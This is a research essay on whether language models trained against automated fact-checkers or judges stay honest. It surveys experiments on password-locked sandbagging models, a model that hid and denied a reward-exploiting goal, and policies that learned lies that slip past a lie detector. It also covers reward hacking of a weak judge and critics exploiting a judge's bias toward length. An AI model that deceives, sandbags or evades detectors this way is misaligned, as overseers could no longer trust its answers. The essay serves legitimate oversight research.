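- Claude Sonnet 3.7 giving wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user appeared to intend harm.
- The same model making false statements in roles taken from the MASK benchmark.
- A model that solved mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password.
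- The model built by Marks and colleagues to exploit reward models, which denied having this goal.

The best combination of methods brought honesty to about 80% or more on the cipher, the harmful questions and MASK. Without the password, the mathematics model recovered 58% of its full performance. The model with the hidden goal was the hardest case. Honesty training reached 36% on it, and prompting alone reached 10%.

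Detecting lies was easier than expected but hard to improve. Asking each model to judge its own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though three of the five models had been trained to lie or conceal something. Using a version trained for honesty as the judge raised this to 0.88. So training a model to make a false statement did not reliably train it to defend that statement elsewhere. The researchers caution that they made little effort to build models that lie consistently, and a policy trained for thousands of steps against a verifier might lie more consistently than theirs.

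In two of the settings, the researchers could establish what the model knew by removing the pressure. They kept questions that the model answered correctly at least 75% of the time in the neutral version or with the password, and counted the model as dishonest if its accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower under pressure or without the password. A policy trained with a verifier has no neutral condition to compare against, because training has changed its parameters for every prompt. An experimenter could create one by giving the verifier's reward only on prompts that carry a particular tag. If the policy answered 350°F with the tag and 450°F without it, its original belief would probably have survived the training. But the policy would also be able to tell from the tag when a verifier was grading it, which could encourage the concealment the experiment is meant to detect.

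The password doesn't settle whether the mathematics model believed the wrong answers it gave without it. Wang and colleagues tested this by having the model write the user's next message. The simulated user said there was a mistake after 77% of the model's wrong answers, but also after 40% of its right ones. The researchers consider this significant but not definitive evidence that the model recognized its errors.

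### Training with a lie detector

A detector that can estimate belief could be used in training, so that the reward depends on honesty as well as on the verifier's verdict. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested a version of this at FAR.AI, a research organization, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They wrote about 65,000 examples, each with a set of facts in the prompt, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. They counted an answer as deceptive if it contradicted those facts.

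The detector was a linear probe trained on 5% of the examples. It helped to label the rest, as follows:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Deceptive, not caught | 2 |
| Truthful | 1 |
| Deceptive, caught | −1 |

These values represent a cheap labeler who prefers a pleasing lie and an expensive one who reviews whatever the detector flags. A reward model was trained on the resulting preferences, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was then trained against it. The detector was not used directly in this last stage.

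Suppose the detector catches a share *t* of lies, and the policy can't tell which ones. The average reward for lying is:

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is greater than the reward of 1 for a truthful answer only if *t* is below one third. With a detector that catches 70% of lies, lying would earn −0.1 on average, so training should clearly favor honesty. But in the experiment, with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained policy's answers were deceptive, and nearly all of them passed the detector used in labeling. The policy had evidently learned to produce the kinds of lies that the detector missed, as pessimists would expect.

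Cundy and Gleave identified three conditions that favored honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** When it caught more than 90% of lies, the policies were mostly honest. In one run with a detector that caught 95%, 8% of sampled answers were lies.
- **A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model.** With a detector that caught about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to about 90% undetected deception.
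- **Less exploration.** Policies that learned from fixed pairs of answers, without generating and testing their own, were deceptive less than 25% of the time at realistic detector accuracies.

The last condition is discouraging for training against a fact-checker because reinforcement learning depends on exploration. A more capable reward model also led to more deception at the same detector accuracy. Model size had no clear effect between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

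In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended the test to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted the penalty during training so that models of every size drifted by the same amount. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The decline was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, but less certain below that. They ran few experiments at the largest size.

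This result gives the optimists limited support. With the less accurate detectors, larger reward models better captured the cheap labeler's preference for undetected lies, which should have made the policies more deceptive. But the larger policies were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and the penalty for drifting kept them close to that starting point. A developer who allowed more drift might lose some of the benefit.

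The detectors also wrongly flagged far more truthful answers when their training data didn't match the test data. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a detector trained on matching data wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other data flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. A fact-checking experiment would probably face this problem, because its detector would have to learn from facts whose status the experimenter knows and then judge many others. If flagged answers lost reward, the policy could learn to avoid honest statements that resemble lies.

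In both studies the prompt contained the relevant facts, so the model had good reason to believe the true answer. The results therefore can't show whether the detectors responded to truth or to belief. A planted falsehood would separate the two. If the policy believes the false figure of 450°F, a detector of false statements should flag 450°F, while a detector of lies should flag the correct figure of 350°F. The standard probes used by Slocum and colleagues classified most of the planted falsehoods they tested as true, so a detector of that kind might well reward the honest but false answer.

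## Where a fact-checker differs from a weak human supervisor

A full planted-fact experiment would show how a policy behaves under one particular verifier. A more capable model might behave differently under human supervision, because a fact-checker is only partly like a person who knows too little. Some of the differences make the experiment's results too optimistic, with more honesty or an easier remedy than human supervisors could expect, while others make the results too pessimistic.

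### Missing documents and missing understanding

The verifier rejects 1930, the true opening year of the Tarn Bridge, because it lacks a document confirming it. If someone adds the county records to its index, it can accept that year the next time. More documents wouldn't help a person who can't follow a mathematical proof, because they may already have every page and still be unable to tell whether it is right.

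*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls these cases "information asymmetric" and "capability asymmetric". It studies debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared both cases. In reading tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, and a tool checked their quotations against it. In other tasks, such as mathematics and logic, debaters and judges had the same text, and most of the judges were weaker models. On the reading tasks, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering alone, but every judge did best when given the article itself. On the other tasks, debate gave moderately weaker judges a small advantage or none.

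A planted-fact experiment therefore overstates how well remedies would work for a weak human supervisor. The best remedy for a missing fact is to supply the document, but this does little for a person who lacks the skill to understand it, and other methods that make up for missing facts may not make up for missing skill either. An experimenter could reduce the problem by leaving the document in the index but making it hard to use. For example, the county ledger might date the opening only by an old accounting calendar, which the policy can convert but a weak reader gets wrong. Testing a weak and a strong reader, each with and without the ledger, would show whether the policy responds to a lack of skill in the same way as to a missing fact.

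A program may also be a poor stand-in for a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected judgments from 507 people and several language models on little-known scientific and technical subjects. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on two-option questions. The models' results were mixed. In tests that did not assign them a starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. These models started out much better informed than the people, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to assume that people and programs respond alike. A small trial in which people check claims using only the verifier's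 documents would be a useful addition.

### A supervisor that asks no questions

Cotra designed sandwiching to test ways of helping a non-expert, and the participants in the test by Bowman and colleagues could question the model as much as they liked. A fixed verifier does not query the policy about how it knows something. An experiment with a fixed verifier therefore underestimates how well oversight can work in general, because it leaves out help that developers could provide.

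In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added a critic to help the judge during training. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy solved difficult mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training, judged whether each answer was right. In the debate version, the policy also played the critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided and earned more reward when the judge rejected it. A comparison run based the reward on the correct answers instead of the judge's decisions.

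| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with critic | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

The critic's main benefit appeared later in training. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the verdicts became less reliable. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak and the verdicts reliable for much longer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, using the run with the judge alone as the baseline. Burns and colleagues define performance gap recovered (PGR) using the supervisor's own performance as the baseline, and the judge itself solved 66.7% of the problems. By that definition, PGR rose from 0.56 with the judge alone to 0.76 with the critic.

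Critics can exploit a judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the judge favored length, so the critiques became very long and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also found that debate adds less when the judge is nearly as good as the critic. On programming problems, upgrading the judge to the debaters' size reduced debate's advantage over a one-sided argument from 0.140 to 0.033 on an accuracy score.

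In the Tarn Bridge example, a critic that shares the policy's parameters would also remember Mara Quist and could object to an invented name. The verifier still couldn't tell which name was right, because neither side could produce a document. The experimenter could let both sides quote from the planted documents and give the verifier a tool that confirms only whether a quotation is genuine, as in the reading tasks. The verifier would start without the fact but could learn it from the quotations.

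### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Being able to question a model doesn't guarantee that people oversee it well. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the conversations from the test by Bowman and colleagues. A longer version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), also gives figures for a replication with a stronger model.

| Average number of messages a participant sent | Before a right answer | Before a wrong answer |
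|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On the original MMLU questions, each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer (an odds ratio of 0.93), and participants did best when they sent no messages. The differences on QuALITY were not significant. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the gains on MMLU came partly from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

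The message counts alone are weak evidence for this, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations under almost any strategy. But a rough calculation shows that the habit could account for the actual score of 75.4%. Participants working alone scored 57.2% on questions with four options. If they either knew an answer or guessed at random, they knew about 43% of the answers. The model also scored 57.2% when asked directly. If it did equally well on the questions that participants didn't know, using its answers for those questions would give a score of 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. This estimate is generous, since questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too.

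The habit would have helped little on QuALITY, where participants didn't have time to read the whole story, so the gains there are better evidence that questioning a model can work. On factual questions, deferring adds only what the person knows and the model doesn't, and this shrinks as models improve.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers and 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answers, which they knew to be right most of the time, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% in a group that also received research advice from GPT-4. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer. On average, research increased participants' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though by less than in its right ones. Participants often explained that they had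 found nothing to contradict the answer.

A verifier that follows the lenient rule is designed to pass every claim it can't check. Suppose it checks 60% of claims perfectly and passes the rest, of which 80% are true. Its verdicts are then right 92% of the time, but 32 of those percentage points come from the policy's own accuracy. If training leads the policy to invent more, so that only half of the uncheckable claims are true, the verifier's accuracy falls to 80%. The reward doesn't change, because the verifier still passes them all.

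An experiment that begins with a truthful policy therefore overestimates a lenient verifier. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with just trusting the model. For a fact-checker, this means including a verifier that accepts everything and scoring silent facts separately. The experimenter could also start one run with a policy that already invents names. A strict verifier penalizes whatever it can't confirm, whereas these participants tended to trust claims they couldn't confirm, so results for silent facts under the strict rule may underestimate human supervisors.

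### A policy that can search for accepted answers

The weak supervisor used by Burns and colleagues labeled a fixed set of examples. The student could copy the mistakes in those labels but could not search for others. Reinforcement learning lets a policy try many answers and repeat those that the verifier accepts, so it can find verifier mistakes that a fixed set of labels would never reveal. Applying the weak-to-strong results to a fact-checking reward is therefore too optimistic. Burns and colleagues left for future work the question of whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable when another model optimized against it.

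Using a larger policy does not obviously protect against this. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training under the weaker verifier with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credits that the reference panel rejected rose about as much as with the original policy.

An experimenter could measure the effect of searching by training two copies of the policy. The first would train on the verifier's fixed verdicts on answers collected before training, and the second would train by reinforcement learning against the same verifier. If only the second copy began to answer 1935 or omit Mara Quist, the search would be the likely cause.

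The experimenter should save both copies at several points, because the damage can come late. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a better judge. They measured how much the policy's writing changes when its prompt includes the grading criteria. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. Under the weaker verifier, it stopped shrinking within about 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

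### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues name two remaining differences between their setup and the supervision of superhuman models. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they will have trained on so much human writing. Their student models had never trained to predict the answers of small models, so copying the supervisor may have been unusually hard, which would make their results too optimistic.

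"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes an experiment that added the weak supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student model needed no skill to copy it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. A simpler test on science questions compared supervisors with equal error rates. Students did far better than a supervisor whose errors were random, but hardly better than one whose answers the students could reproduce exactly.

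A fact-checker whose source the policy has read is closer to this extreme than the original experiments were. This setup may even be too pessimistic, since a person's beliefs are not written down in one place for a policy to read. An experimenter could control how much the policy has read by writing an invented encyclopedia for the verifier and training one policy on all of it, another on half and a third on none. If conformity rose steeply with exposure, the result for human supervisors would depend on how well future models can predict those supervisors.

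### Knowledge that somebody has already written down

Burns and colleagues call the other difference *pretraining leakage*. Their student models had probably read people's answers to questions like those in the tests, so the weak labels only had to bring out something the models had already seen people do. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text and could be harder to draw out, so this difference also makes the results too optimistic.

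"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model has never seen put into words, using image models that had learned only from unlabeled pictures. Two of these models were trained on labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. They reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.58 and 0.42. Weak labels can therefore draw out such knowledge, at least for recognizing images.

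Invented facts can't have leaked into pretraining, but planting them creates a similar problem. If thousands of documents state that Mara Quist was the toll-keeper, the policy only has to repeat a familiar sentence. The documents could instead include her wage records and a letter about the toll-house keys, so that the policy has to infer her job. The experimenter would then need to confirm, before verifier training, that the policy had inferred it.

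Christiano raises a related concern in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Honest answers to questions about French sentences resemble text that is common in pretraining data, while convincing nonsense about them does not. A model might therefore answer honestly because such text is familiar. This would stop working on questions that nobody can answer, because the data contains no honest answers to them. A question about a toll-keeper has the same weakness as a test of honesty, since the answer resembles other local history.

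His remedy is to use a subject the model has never read about. For instance, a model that has read nothing about the video game StarCraft could play it and have to explain what is happening. In a fact-checking version, the policy could learn an invented game by playing it, then answer questions about the game while the verifier has only part of the rulebook.

Tests of methods for drawing out a model's knowledge can be too easy, even when the model clearly has that knowledge. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) examined methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy questions. They argue that in earlier tests, nothing in the data was more noticeable to the model than truth. When they added a character who agreed at random with either the right or the wrong solution to a mathematics problem,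 the methods became less accurate. Most methods also sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. No method worked reliably on all their tests.

For a policy that knows the verifier's encyclopedia, "what the encyclopedia says" could similarly be more noticeable than "what is true". A planted-fact experiment should therefore include conflicting facts for which the encyclopedia's version is widely repeated and others for which it is obscure.

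### Facts with nothing around them

Experts can check most of what they know against other things they know. A doctor who doubts a dose can compare it with the patient's weight, similar drugs and earlier cases. Mara Quist's name has no such connections, so the policy can give an invented name without contradicting anything. In this respect the experiment makes supervision look harder than it is, because a lie about a real subject has to agree with many other facts that a supervisor might check.

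The experimenter could plant groups of connected facts and give the verifier some of them. For example, a verifier with a record of Quist collecting tolls on the bridge in 1932 would have evidence against an opening year of 1935. Varying the number of such links would show whether the policy conforms less when a false answer is easier to catch.

But supervisors may not make good use of the links between claims. Carro and colleagues tested whether people who had read a debate about one claim also judged a related claim more accurately. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not significant.

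The censored models studied by Casademunt and colleagues avoid the problem of isolated facts, because the information they withhold is about real events that are connected to much else in their training data. Removing one well-documented event from the verifier's index would have the same advantage.

### What an imperfect model can refute

Defenders of such experiments reply that nobody can run the real experiment. *Testbed evals*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a superhuman system's behavior could look good without being good, and that observing it in some settings would itself be dangerous. Researchers therefore have to use stand-ins. Burns and colleagues recommend listing the assumptions behind each stand-in and testing how much the results change when those assumptions change.

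An experiment with an imperfect stand-in can still refute a training method. If a method fails under conditions easier than the real ones, there is little reason to trust it under harder ones. Suppose thousands of documents state the planted facts plainly, and the policy still learns to give the encyclopedia's year on questions kept out of training. It would then be hard to argue that the same reward will bring out knowledge nobody has written down. Success under easy conditions is much weaker evidence about how the method would do under harder ones.

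This argument works only for differences that make honesty easier in the experiment than under a human supervisor. If a policy fails in an experiment with isolated facts and a verifier that can't ask questions, optimists can fairly blame those two features. An experimenter who wants a convincing negative result should therefore add a critic and connected facts first, and can leave the differences that favor honesty in place.

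Optimists might also expect more capable models to generalize better. If current models fail such tests, Christiano is skeptical that later ones will pass just because they are smarter, since the models tested already have the relevant knowledge. But the larger students in the experiments by Burns and colleagues copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, so a negative result would be worth repeating with policies of several sizes.

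These experiments are relevant to fact-checking even if a fact-checker is a poor stand-in for a human supervisor. Researchers already train language models against automatic fact-checkers, and if a policy learned to withhold facts from one, that would reveal a fault in the training method.
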